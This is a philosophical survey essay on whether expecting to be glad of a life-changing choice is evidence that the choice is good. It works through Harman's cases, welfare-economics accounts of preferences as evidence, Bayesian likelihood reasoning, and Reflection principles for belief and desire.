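# Whether predicting your future preferences can tell you if changing them is good

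## What does it mean for a predicted preference to count as evidence?

People deciding whether to emigrate, convert to a religion or have a child often predict that they will be glad they did it, and they take the prediction as a reason to go ahead. Philosophers and economists have studied this inference because many choices change the person who makes them. Moving abroad, for example, often changes people so that they like their new life, and it is not obvious that approval produced in this way shows that the move was good. The problem belongs partly to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and partly to ethics, especially the study of well-being, which asks what makes a life go well for the person living it.

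In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes deciding one night whether to work on a philosophy paper or go out to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. That looks like good reasoning. She then imagines a drug that warps people's perception of the world. Those who take it make terrible choices and suffer serious harm from them, yet they are happy with each choice as they make it and glad they took the drug. Someone who knew all this beforehand could truthfully say "if I take it, I'll be glad I did", but would be foolish to conclude that they should take it. Both arguments start from the same kind of premise, so whatever makes the first argument good must lie in how the gladness comes about.

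Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise. A preference here is an all-things-considered ranking of one outcome above another, and it can concern the past as well as the future. Gladness is therefore an attitude and need not be a feeling. For example, a woman can be miserable throughout her divorce and still prefer having left. Later endorsement means preferring, after a change, that the change took place.

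Some changes of preference are shallow. A man who runs to lower his blood pressure, and stops when his doctor explains that it isn't helping, still wants lower blood pressure and has only learned something about how to get it. If he instead keeps running, and after a year wants to race for its own sake and would go on even if it did his health no good, his preferences have changed fundamentally. A fundamental preference change is a change in what a person ultimately wants that is not explained by learning new facts about how to get what he already wanted. The runner will very likely endorse having started. Whether his endorsement shows that starting was good for him depends in part on what "good for him" means.

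### A sign of the good, or a part of it

Theories of well-being fall into three families, which Fumagalli (2025) sets out at the start of *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Mental-state theories measure how well a life goes by the person's experiences. The best known is hedonism, which counts pleasure and the absence of pain. According to desire-satisfaction theories (Fumagalli speaks of preferences), a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not it brings her any pleasant feeling. According to objective theories, goods such as health, education and friendship benefit a person whatever she feels or wants.

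A predicted preference can bear on well-being in two ways. It has an evidential role when it indicates that an option is good without making it good, as a favourable review indicates that a restaurant cooks well. It has a constitutive role when satisfying it is part of what makes the option good, as a diner's enjoyment is part of what makes a meal good. For a hedonist, the runner's later endorsement can only be evidence, because a ranking of outcomes is not itself a pleasure. An objective theorist will usually agree, and will look instead at the runner's health and his friends at the running club. Only a desire theorist can hold that satisfying the runner's new preference itself benefits him.

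When a choice produces the preference, the wish to have made the change is satisfied as soon as it exists, because the change has already happened. This has an awkward consequence for that view. On the simplest desire theory, it counts somewhat in favour of every change that brings about its own endorsement, including taking the drug. Desire theorists can reply that only informed preferences count, meaning those people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Fumagalli distinguishes these from actual preferences and defends the view that satisfying them constitutes welfare. The drug-taker's approval is then excluded because it depends on a warped view of the world. But the runner is mistaken about nothing, and excluding preferences that rest on error does not obviously exclude one that a change instilled without any error.

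A predicted preference may count for something without settling the matter. If it is a sign of what is good for a person, other evidence can outweigh it, and if it is part of what is good for her, other goods can. What is good for a person can also differ from what she should do. Harman concluded that she *should* work on the paper. If she had promised to take a friend to the film, that promise would have weighed against staying in, even though she might still have been glad of the finished pages the next day.

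### Preferences as indicators in welfare economics

Cost-benefit analysis, the usual method for comparing public policies, takes what people would pay for an outcome as a sign of their preferences, and measures their welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, concede that welfare and preference satisfaction are different things, since people often want things for the sake of others, and false beliefs lead them to want what is worse for themselves. They still defend the practice because they think preferences can be evidence of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences are "reliable indicators of what is good for them". Economists can rely on that connection without first deciding which philosophical theory of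 well-being is true.

In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch says the account requires that a person has true beliefs about the available options, is competent to judge what is good for her, and is choosing for her own good. His example is a drink laced with arsenic. A person who knows about the arsenic, understands that dying would be bad for her and is looking after herself will refuse the drink, and her refusal is good evidence that drinking it would harm her. The inference fails if any of the conditions is not met. She may never have heard of arsenic, she may be too distressed to judge, or she may drink to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned.

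The same conditions apply to predicted gladness. Harman describes an exploration on which misleading evidence would convince her that she had made an important discovery and that the trip had been worthwhile. Her gladness on returning would rest on a false belief. The drug impairs both beliefs and judgement. A person who gives her lunch to a starving stranger will probably be glad she did, even though she is no better fed for it. Her gladness may show that she did right, but it is poor evidence that the gift was good *for her*. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman concludes that policymakers have little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare.

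Someone still has to judge whether the conditions hold, and that seems to require the theory of well-being that the account was meant to avoid. According to Hersch, Hausman answers that we can judge this without a theory, using platitudes such as "enjoyment makes a life better" and "illness makes it worse." Hersch replies that platitudes equally support other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy, so the account gives no reason to follow preferences when the measures conflict. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, accepts that preferences may be fallible evidence but asks for more work to show that they are reliable enough, or the best evidence available. I think the basic idea survives both objections. But they do mean that a person who expects to be glad of a change, and also expects to lose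 sleep and friends because of it, cannot use the evidential account to show that the gladness is the better guide.

The difficulty grows when a policy changes the preferences economists would use to judge it. Economists call such preferences endogenous, and Beck (2026) applies the evidential account to them in *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare*. In 2007 the city of Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Many residents objected, and some protested. Once the car-free zone existed, approval was high. Perhaps the residents had learned something, such as that the shops they feared for would survive, which would make their later view better informed. Or perhaps they prefer whatever arrangement is in place, and would have changed their minds again if the cars had returned. Beck does not claim to know which explanation is right.

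One remedy is to trust whichever preference fits best with the person's other attitudes. If a man always takes cake in the canteen, but regrets it and means to run a marathon, we can say he prefers fruit. Beck thinks this works for canteens but fails for large changes, because a large change is likely to shift the other attitudes too. He proposes treating the conflicting preferences as a range. Suppose an energy-efficient appliance has an even chance of gaining its buyer 1,500 euros or losing her 1,000. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the appliance is worth −250 euros to her (half of 1,500 minus half of 2,000). If she weighs them equally, it is worth 250 euros. A law requiring the appliance could move her from the first valuation to the second merely by making the gamble normal. On Beck's proposal, the law's effect on her welfare is therefore somewhere between −250 and 250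 euros, which leaves open whether it helps or harms her.

Because this account treats preferences only as evidence of welfare, economists can also use other evidence, such as a randomised trial that measures welfare independently of preferences. Beck adds that policymakers should stay within the range that people's preferences mark out, even when they have strong evidence for going outside it, because a legitimate policy has to respect what people value. This limit concerns legitimacy and implies nothing about what is good for people.

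Beck denies that preferences help make things good for us, relying on an argument from the philosopher Richard Kraut. Kraut imagines a miracle that removes a person's desire for something good and leaves the rest of the world as it was. He thinks the thing would still be good for her, so her desire didn't make it good. The argument is persuasive for health but much less so for a stamp collection, which seems to lose most of its value to a collector who no longer cares about stamps. Fumagalli is among those who resist it. We don't need to settle this dispute to use a forecast as evidence, because both sides need to know when gladness is a sign of anything.

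### The likelihood test

Gladness supports the claim that a change is good only if gladness is likelier when the change is good than when it is bad. This is an ordinary rule of probability. Write P(glad | good) for the probability that a person will be glad of the change, given that it is good. By Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(good | glad) = P(glad | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(glad | good) × P(good) + P(glad | bad) × P(bad)]

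Suppose someone is considering a career change and has no idea whether it would be good, so her prior probability that it is good is 0.5. (The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a study.) If she would have a 0.90 chance of being glad of a good change and a 0.30 chance of being glad of a bad one, learning that she will be glad raises the probability that the change is good to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. But if people who make this change nearly always come to approve of it, with chances of 0.95 if it is good and 0.90 if it is bad, the same news raises the probability only to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45), or about 0.51.

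Near-universal approval makes gladness much more probable (92.5 per cent overall, against 60 per cent), but also much weaker evidence. A person who reports that she is almost certain to be glad has not yet said how likely she would be to feel the same about a mistake, and we need to know that to judge what her gladness shows. *Failing* to be glad would be far more informative here, because it would lower the probability that the change is good from 0.5 to a third.

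Her prior matters as well. If she had begun with good reasons to think the change was bad, and a prior of 0.1 that it was good, the chances of 0.90 and 0.30 would have raised that probability to 0.25. Her predicted gladness would have been some evidence that the change was good, but the change would still probably have been a mistake.

Harman's choice to work on a paper instead of seeing a film passes the test. By the next day she knows how the evening went, and if the work had been a waste, she would probably notice and wish she had seen the film. The drug fails because its taker would be glad whatever it did to her. Philosophers call this kind of fact a defeater, because it cancels the support a predicted preference would otherwise give. A defeater doesn't require delusion. If the people of Ljubljana would approve of any street plan they had, their approval of the current one is no evidence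 for it, however well they understand the traffic. Harman sets the drug and the exploration aside as easy cases, and argues that even when someone's gladness is perfectly reasonable, it can be for the worse of two options.

The test also shows that a forecast sometimes adds no evidence. Harman describes a choice between a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks and a lower-paid job that leaves time for family. Picturing each life may remind the chooser of things she knew but had not weighed, such as what her evenings would be like, and then the forecast adds something. But if she expects to be glad of the second job only because she has already judged it better, the forecast repeats that judgement, and treating it as further support would count the same evidence twice. She also needs some idea of what each life would be like before she can estimate how likely she is to be glad of it. Such an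 idea is harder to form for a transformative experience, which teaches a person something she could not have known without it and also changes her core preferences.

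## When should you adopt now a preference you expect to have later?

Philosophers first worked out an answer to this question for beliefs. Suppose you are certain that tomorrow, after reading a better forecast, you will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday. It would be odd to be only 40 per cent confident today. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen turned this thought into a general rule, which he called Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it in terms of credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. If P₁ is a person's credence now and P₂ her credence later, then

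P₁(A, given that P₂(A) = r) = r

Supposing she will later believe A to degree r, a person should believe A to degree r now. If she doesn't know what her credence will be, she should average the possibilities. For example, someone who thinks it equally likely that she will be 60 or 70 per cent confident of rain should now be 65 per cent confident.

The rule treats a person's later self as an expert. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, compares the later self to a weather forecaster. He adopts his forecaster's credence in rain because she has all his information about the weather and more, and because he trusts how she reasons from it. He would stop if she were drunk, or if he had secretly been seeding the clouds and so knew something important that she didn't.

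A later self can fall short in the same ways, and Briggs collects the counterexamples. Knowing that you are about to take a drug that makes people 99 per cent confident they can fly by flapping their arms gives you no reason to think you can fly. If you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget it, you will later be only 10 per cent confident that you ate it, because that is how often you have it for dinner. You shouldn't lower your confidence to 10 per cent now. Evidence can also mislead your later self. In one example, you are 90 per cent sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed, and you know he is eloquent enough to make you certain that he knows. You will then believe whatever he tells you about the coin, but you would be wrong to treat that future certainty as proof now. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw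 that he would not be himself when he heard the Sirens.

Elga repairs Reflection for cases of forgetting by asking what your later self would believe if she regained the information she has lost. Briggs instead restricts Reflection to people who are certain that they will learn only truths and will respond by conditionalising, which means adopting the credences they already had on the supposition that what they learn is true. With that restriction and some idealising assumptions, Reflection follows from the probability calculus. Briggs adds that someone who is nearly certain of updating in this way should come close to obeying Reflection.

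One of Briggs's counterexamples is especially similar to a change of preference. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where all the professors are voluntarists, who think that people may to some extent choose what to believe. She is 90 per cent confident that studying there would make her a theist. Nobody there would drug her or lie to her, and she would forget nothing. But her standards for judging evidence would change, so her expected conversion is not evidence that God exists.

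### From belief to desire

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a matching principle for desires, which he calls Desire Reflection. Let Des₁(X) be how desirable X is to a person now, all things considered, and Des₂(X) how desirable it will be to her later. The principle requires that

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

where E₁ is the average she now expects, weighting each possible later value by its probability. (Some theorists doubt that we can compare the strength of desires at different times, so Arntzenius asks only that some permissible way of assigning the numbers makes the equation true.) In this report's terms, desire reflection is the whole family of such principles, and this is its best-known member.

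In Arntzenius's first argument, you get orange juice from a juice stand every morning by default. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead on the day after tomorrow, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change the order back. The merchant can therefore take 20 cents from you and bring you the juice you would have had anyway. Arntzenius grants that you could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still finds such a foreseeable switch in desires deeply worrying. The example shows that your two preferences work badly together, but not that today's preference is the one to give up, since you would also save the money if you could stop yourself from switching back.

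The principle allows foreseeable changes of taste. In a note to *No Regrets*, Arntzenius explains that you can prefer the taste of bananas today while knowing that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But you can't want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch. This is easy to accept because you presumably want to enjoy your lunch on both days, and the change of taste only changes which fruit you will enjoy.

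Arntzenius relies on a weaker version of the principle, which says that learning alone should never produce a mismatch between your present desires and the ones you expect to have later. He argues for it by imagining a friend who shares your beliefs and your utilities (numbers that measure how much you value each outcome) but then learns something more. The friend is not allowed to tell you what she learned, only to advise you what to do. You should surely take her advice. If your future self differs from you only in having learned more, she is in the same position as the friend.

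For example, suppose you are offered a job that is worth 10 to you if the work is interesting and 0 if it is dull. You think it is interesting with probability 0.7, and you will find out tomorrow whatever you decide. Your expected valuation tomorrow is therefore 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The job is also worth 7 to you today, because today's valuation averages the same possibilities with the same weights.

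Now suppose that instead of finding out about the work, you will take a pill that makes you rate the job 10 whatever it is like. Your expected later valuation is 10, so under unrestricted Desire Reflection, you should value the job at 10 today. But you would give that rating whether or not the work is interesting, so it fails the likelihood test and gives you no information about the job. The probability that the work is interesting is still 0.7, and the job is still worth 7 by your current preferences.

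Many real changes lie between these two cases. Imagine a weaker pill that has an even chance of working. If it fails, you find out what the work is like. You will rate the job 10 if the work is interesting (0.7), and also if it is dull and the pill works (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). If a reliable informant told you today that you were going to rate it 10, the probability that the work was interesting would rise to 0.7 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.82. You should then value the job at about 8.2 rather than 10, because the later rating is evidence that the work is interesting but could also be the pill's effect.

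A desire theorist may still raise the valuation on the grounds that the later preference is itself part of what makes the outcome good for you. That reason doesn't depend on expertise, and the comparison with a better-informed friend doesn't support it.

### When the choice is itself evidence

In the job example, what you would learn didn't depend on what you chose. Without that condition, the leading theories of rational choice disagree about Desire Reflection. Evidential decision theorists rank an act by the outcomes they would expect if they learned they had performed it, while causal decision theorists rank it by what it would cause.

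Arntzenius separates them with a version of Newcomb's problem. Mary can take box A alone, or both box A and box B, which contains $1. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. On the evidential calculation, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = $2. Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone acts on it, she sees what is in the boxes, though by then she is no longer sure what she typed. Whether box A is empty or holds $10, she will think it would have been better by $1 to take both. So if Mary follows the evidential calculation, she prefers one box while knowing that she will later prefer two, although she only learns something in between.

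The mismatch arises because evidential decision theory and Desire Reflection weight what Mary might learn by different probabilities. Let p be Mary's probability that box A contains $10. Her expected later valuation is 10p for box A alone and 10p + 1 for both boxes, so it is higher for both boxes whatever p is. The evidential calculation instead sets this probability to 0.9 when Mary considers taking one box and 0.1 when she considers taking both, because each choice is evidence about what the predictor did. In general, an evidential decision theorist weights each thing E that she might learn by P(E given A), its probability on the supposition that she does A, whereas the expectation in Desire Reflection uses P(E). The causal calculation uses the same p for both options, so it satisfies Desire Reflection here. In the job example, P(E given A) equals P(E), so evidential and causal decision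 theory agree.

Arntzenius counts this against evidential decision theory. In the blog post *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz replies with an ordinary lottery. Mary can buy a $1 ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. Buying is plainly right, since it is worth about $499 and not buying is worth about 10 cents. Later, having forgotten whether she bought a ticket, Mary learns whether she won. In either case she will hope she didn't buy one, because $1,000 is better than $999 and losing nothing is better than losing $1. She was right to buy even though she was certain all along that she would end up with this preference.

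Schwarz concludes that rationality does not require the expectation form of the principle. He keeps a conditional form, modelled on van Fraassen's: on the supposition that learning will later lead you to value something at x, you should value it at x now. Mary satisfies this form because if she hasn't bought a ticket and will soon value that at $1,000, she must have won without paying, which is already worth $1,000 to her. The lottery doesn't refute everything Arntzenius claims. When outcomes are a matter of chance, he says only that causal decision theorists can satisfy the principle for information available before they act, and Mary hears the result afterwards. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, goes further, arguing that a causal decision theorist can rationally do what she knows she will regret.

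A later post by Schwarz, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, separates two meanings of "prefer". Preferring A can mean that you would be more pleased to hear you had done A, which is its news value, or that you think A is the better choice. The lottery shows that news value can violate the principle. Schwarz still finds it highly plausible that if you would think A the better choice whatever the answer to some question, you should think so before you know the answer. This version of the principle favours taking both boxes, and he thinks defenders of evidential decision theory need to explain what is wrong with it.

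Arif Ahmed offers a counterexample to the principle that you should adopt now a preference you expect to have whatever you learn. Before a battle, you can spend your money on armour or on drink, and the sensible choice is armour. Then a time-traveller offers to tell you whether you will survive. The armour is a waste of money if you are going to die, and you don't need it if you are going to live, so it seems that you would prefer the drink whatever you heard. Schwarz objects that someone who hears that she will die, and who means to go without armour, should think it quite likely that armour would have stopped the fatal blow, so she can hardly be content with the drink. He suspects that people will judge this case as they judge Newcomb's problem, in which case it doesn't advance the dispute.

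For most life-changing choices, the dispute matters less than it might seem. Taking a job doesn't change whether it is interesting, even if taking it is the only way to find out. But taking it may strongly affect whether you come to *like* it, and anyone who uses the expectation that she will like it as evidence has to allow for that.

### Could every preference be an estimate of one correct utility?

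The argument about the better-informed friend assumed that the friend had the same utilities as you. A fundamental preference change breaks that assumption. One way to restore it is to treat all of a person's utilities, earlier and later, as estimates of the same thing. Pettigrew (2018) examines this proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* and calls it the One True Utility Solution. On this view, there is a single correct utility function, which assigns every outcome its real value. A person's utility for an outcome is her expectation of its correct value, given her credences about which function is correct. A new parent who says that holding the baby taught her the importance of family is then reporting a discovery.

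Pettigrew shows that, if this is right and a person obeys van Fraassen's Reflection, it makes no difference whether she decides by her present utilities or by the average of those she expects to have. He also assumes she thinks the state of the world has no bearing on which utilities are correct. His example is Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She thinks the correct value of a soldier's life is equally likely to be 9 or 1, so she values enlisting at 5. By 30, whether or not she enlists, she will have become 90 per cent confident of one figure or the other. She will then value enlisting at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. She thinks these equally likely too, so the average is 5, the same as her present utility.

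Unlike Effie, Fernando can tell which way his values will move. His pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision later. He wants to accept, but he knows he will prefer by retirement to leave the money to his children. Under Reflection, he should already have the preference he expects to have then. Pettigrew thinks the natural response is that Fernando's values will drift without his learning anything, and that he should no more defer to his retired self than someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms, and expects to believe he is floating in outer space, should start believing it now.

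That suggests deferring to your later views only if they are rational and you will reach them rationally. Pettigrew doesn't think this is enough either. Fernando's partner, Franklin, prefers health charities to educational ones and knows that he will come to prefer educational ones. He regards both rankings, and the gradual move between them, as reasonable. Pettigrew compares him to an investor whose evidence about a stock-market crash permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47, and who drifts from 0.45 to 0.46 without learning anything. The later credence is as rational as the earlier one but no better informed, so the investor has no obligation to adopt it in advance.

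You can learn from a later view even when you shouldn't adopt it. Pettigrew borrows a case in which ten people judge the same evidence. Exactly nine always reach the right verdict, and each person is equally likely to be the one who is wrong, so you are 90 per cent confident in your own verdict. If you ask one of the others at random and she disagrees, your confidence should fall to 50 per cent, halfway between your view and hers. If she agrees, it should rise to 100 per cent, which is higher than either of you started with. The same figures hold if the other nine people are your future selves. How far you should move depends on how well their opinions track the truth, as it did with the weaker pill.

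So the proposal does have an answer for Franklin. He should decide by his present credences about what is valuable, after adjusting them for whatever his later opinion indicates. Pettigrew thinks this would be fair to his later self, because people who disagree about a fact are all trying to get the same thing right. If preferences are not attempts to get something right, the later self has a complaint, since Franklin has treated his values as mere data. (Pettigrew's own theory gives weight to the values of each self.)

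He rejects the proposal because it needs too many facts about value. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the proposal also requires facts about whether a life among books is better than a life among nature, or playing in a band better than studying particle physics, and by exactly how much. Without these facts, there is no single function for Franklin's earlier and later preferences to estimate.

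A subjective reading of "good" avoids the need for such facts, but it doesn't give Franklin the benefits of the proposal. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) defends the idea that a rational person's desires match her expectations of goodness, against David Lewis's argument that this conflicts with standard decision theory. It also points out that "good" need not mean objectively good. A subjectivist can take it to mean whatever satisfies the person's considered desires, which makes the idea easier to accept. But if Franklin's considered desires change, "good" means one thing for him now and another at retirement, so his two rankings no longer estimate the same quantity.

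### Which changes make a later self an expert?

A later self is an expert for you if learning what she will have learned would lead you from your present aims to her preference. Her new information has to be true, and she has to reason well from it. She must also still have the relevant information you have now, or you must be able to correct for what she has lost. One way to check is to imagine reading a letter from her that contains all her evidence, without having the experiences that changed her in other ways. If the letter would change your mind, her preference is a sign that there is evidence you would accept.

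A man takes up running for his blood pressure and comes to love racing for its own sake. If his later self could write to him before he started, he could learn how much he will enjoy the races and how many friends he will make. That is a good reason to start if he already cares about enjoyment and friendship. But learning this need not make him want to race even when he expects no enjoyment or health benefit from it. That part of his later preference comes from the change itself, and he has no reason to adopt it now unless there is a correct value to place on racing that he has so far missed.

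Even a trustworthy expert deserves only limited trust. Elga would believe his weather forecaster if she were confident that it would snow, but if she were confident that it would rain aubergines, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Similarly, a person who learns that in ten years she will approve of cruelty has learned that something will go wrong with her. The likelihood test is for less extreme forecasts.

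A later preference can also be well informed and reasonable without being an expert judgment of the choice. A parent who loves her child prefers having had that child to having had any other, and she need not be mistaken. But her preference comes from an attachment that did not exist when she was deciding, and Harman's main counterexamples depend on attachments of this kind.

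## Can it be reasonable to be glad of the worse choice?

In one of Harman's cases, a couple have a deaf baby, Stevie. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and learn to talk, though he would never hear as well as most people. His parents would rather not put him through surgery. They have deaf friends who value their lives in deaf communities and don't wish they had been cured in infancy, and the friends' own parents don't wish it either. Stevie's parents therefore expect that if they refuse the implant, they will one day love the deaf man he has become and be glad they refused. They conclude that they should refuse.

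In the second case, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of conceiving a child. She knows that being a mother will be easier when she is older, and that having a child now will make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Finally, Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't now mind what others would call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those changes.

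The gladness in these cases doesn't depend on a drug or a false belief. Yet the girl should clearly wait, and Harman thinks Stevie's parents should choose the implant. She thinks the army argument goes wrong in the same way, although it looks more plausible.

### What love does to a preference

Harman suggests that people who reason like this are relying on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which is related to Arntzenius's. According to the principle, a person should prefer now that something be true if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. Strictly, it applies only to someone who has already made up her mind, because until then she can't predict which preference she will have. Stevie's parents could therefore use it to justify a refusal they had already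 settled on, but not to decide whether to refuse.

The principle's conditions exclude the drug and the misleading exploration. One might say that love makes people worse judges, in which case the conditions would exclude Stevie's parents too. On this view, anyone who can see that one outcome is better in every way she ought to care about should prefer it. Harman finds this idea attractive but false. The parents of a grown deaf son can admit that his life and theirs would have gone better with the implant. But he would also have had a very different personality and sense of himself. They love him as he is, so it is reasonable for them not to wish he had turned out so differently.

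Harman doesn't claim that love extends to everything about a person. A mother can wish that her daughter had never gone through a terrible ordeal, even if it partly formed the daughter's character. Harman thinks the parents' preference is reasonable in itself, like a belief supported by evidence, and not because it does them good, as a comforting delusion might.

If she is right, Reflection for Desires is false. The parents are later glad because they have come to love someone. They may have learned nothing since the decision, and their judgment may not have improved. While Stevie is a baby, they don't yet love the adult he may become, so they don't yet have the reason that will make their later preference reasonable. They can foresee having it, but the fourteen-year-old girl can also foresee loving her child, and she should still wait.

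### Why beliefs are different

According to Harman, none of this threatens van Fraassen's principle for beliefs. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change between now and next year, so a later self with evidence at least as good is trying to get the same thing right. Preferences have no such fixed aim, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves and who she has become. Someone can reasonably prefer to avoid a terrible experience this year and then, once it has shaped her character, reasonably prefer that it happened.

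The philosopher Karen Bennett worried that this contrast doesn't hold, because the principle for beliefs seems to fail too. The young mother will later reasonably believe "it is reasonable of me to prefer that I conceived young", but she can't reasonably believe it beforehand. Harman answers that this belief implicitly refers to a time. The mother will believe that her preference is reasonable at that later time, and at fourteen she can already believe that it will be.

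Philip Pettit objected that the cases refute the principle only where love is involved. Harman replied that once we know a general claim is false, we have no reason to believe a restricted version of it. That reply is too sweeping, because the part of a later preference that comes from learning something can still give a person a reason now, as it did for the runner. The reservist, for example, might learn that her habit of challenging authority had mostly made her miserable.

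An example from Derek Parfit answers Pettit better, though Harman uses it for another purpose. A patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday she would choose Sunday. When she wakes on Sunday, she can't remember whether she has had the operation, and she hopes it was on Saturday, because then the pain is over. Some philosophers call this hope irrational, since on Thursday it would have been unreasonable to prefer the Saturday operation. Harman replies that a preference that was unreasonable earlier can be reasonable later. The case doesn't involve love, so if the patient's hope is reasonable, things other than attachment can also change what people may reasonably prefer.

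Philosophers also disagree about whether love is the right explanation in the young mother's case. In *The Ethics of Existence*, Setiya (2014) argues that people should often affirm an inadvisable decision to have a child because of the moral impact of the child's existence, not because of attachment. This explanation fits the mother, whose decision settled who would exist, but it doesn't obviously apply to Stevie's parents, because Stevie exists whatever they choose. In *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, Golub (2019) appeals to both attachments and a person's biographical identity, which might also cover the reservist.

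### If deafness is not worse

Harman believes that deafness limits a person's life in important ways and that the distinctive experiences of deaf culture don't make up for what is lost. Many deaf people disagree. Howard (2015) also disagrees in *Transforming Others*, seeing no sufficient reason to think that Stevie's life as a whole would go better with an implant. Much of Harman's argument still holds if they are right.

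Reflection for Desires implies that the parents *should* prefer to refuse the implant. Harman needs only to deny this to refute the principle, and she could deny it even if both choices were acceptable. The girl's case refutes the principle without involving deafness. It also refutes the weaker principle that if you expect to reasonably prefer something later, it is reasonable, though not obligatory, to prefer it now.

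Harman does need the disputed premise that deafness is worse for her boldest conclusion, that someone can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The young mother's case doesn't establish this. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so the outcome she prefers is better for the child she has. Her case shows only that a person can reasonably be glad of a choice that was worse for her and worse overall. Stevie would exist with or without the implant, so his parents could prefer an outcome that is worse in every respect, but only if deafness is worse.

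Harman also doesn't need the premise to answer an argument that some deaf adults make against implants. These adults are glad that nobody cured them, and they think everyone should prefer that they weren't cured. They infer that everyone should have preferred this when these adults were babies and, since their case isn't special, that nobody should cure deafness in any baby. Harman rejects the inference about the past because deafness has shaped the adults whom people now value, but it hadn't yet shaped them when they were babies. This objection would hold even if deaf and hearing lives were equally good, although the argument's conclusion might then be true for other reasons.

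### Are these preferences adaptive?

A less friendly objection to the deaf adults' argument is that their preferences are adaptive. An adaptive preference is formed by adjusting to the available options, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Barnes (2009) opposes dismissing disabled people's preferences in this way. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, she argues that physical disability doesn't by itself make a life better or worse, though it can harm particular people and some of the harms would remain in a much more inclusive society.

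According to a review of *The Minority Body* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Barnes concentrates on an account of adaptive preference associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. On this account, a preference is adaptive if it is for something less than the best and arose because the person's options were limited. A critic who uses the account against deaf people's testimony must therefore already know that being deaf is worse, which the testimony puts in doubt. Barnes calls the habit of dismissing such reports a testimonial injustice, the wrong of giving someone's word less credit than it deserves. She also distrusts the common-sense view that disability makes life worse. In a passage quoted in Marsh's *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?* (2019), she points out that in the 1950s most people thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being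 straight.

Some disabled people's preferences may still be adaptive. But Stramondo argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preference, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, supports a general claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

Harman agrees with Barnes that a deaf woman who is glad to be deaf need not be misguided. But she thinks the woman's gladness would be reasonable whether or not deafness was worse, so it can't show that a deaf life is as good as a hearing one. By the same reasoning, the gladness of adults who received implants as children can't show that implants are better. Reports from either group about their friendships, work and everyday communication do bear directly on how their lives are going, whether or not they would change the past.

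The comparison with sexual orientation is harder for Harman to answer. She accepts that racism and homophobia burden many children, but denies that parents should change a child's race or orientation if they could. She suggests that those burdens come almost entirely from prejudice, whereas most of the burdens of deafness don't, though she calls the question hard. This answer won't satisfy someone who thinks deafness is difficult mostly because other people fail to accommodate it.

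### When gladness is still a sign

Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually a good, though always defeasible, reason to believe that one should do something. This is because she considers her choice between the paper and the film typical. In that case, the fact that things would go better if she worked explained both why she would be glad and why she should work.

Her list of defeaters, which she says is only partial, has four entries:

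- The gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would result from misleading evidence.
- It would arise from love for someone or attachment to them.
- It would arise from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

Someone who knows one of these facts and still relies on her future gladness is reasoning badly, while someone who doesn't know it may just be unlucky despite reasoning well. The likelihood test suggests that defeat comes in degrees, although the list makes it look all-or-nothing. For example, if a father would love his son whatever happened, but would still regret a decision that made the boy miserable, his expected gladness remains some evidence that the decision is good for his son.

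Harman credits the philosopher Caspar Hare with a simpler diagnosis, that a fact which depends on doing something can't justify doing it. The fourteen-year-old girl will prefer having conceived at that age only if she conceives then, so she can't use that preference to justify the decision. The woman choosing between working on her paper and going to a film is in a different position. She will wish she had worked even if she goes to the film, so her preference for working doesn't depend on her choice.

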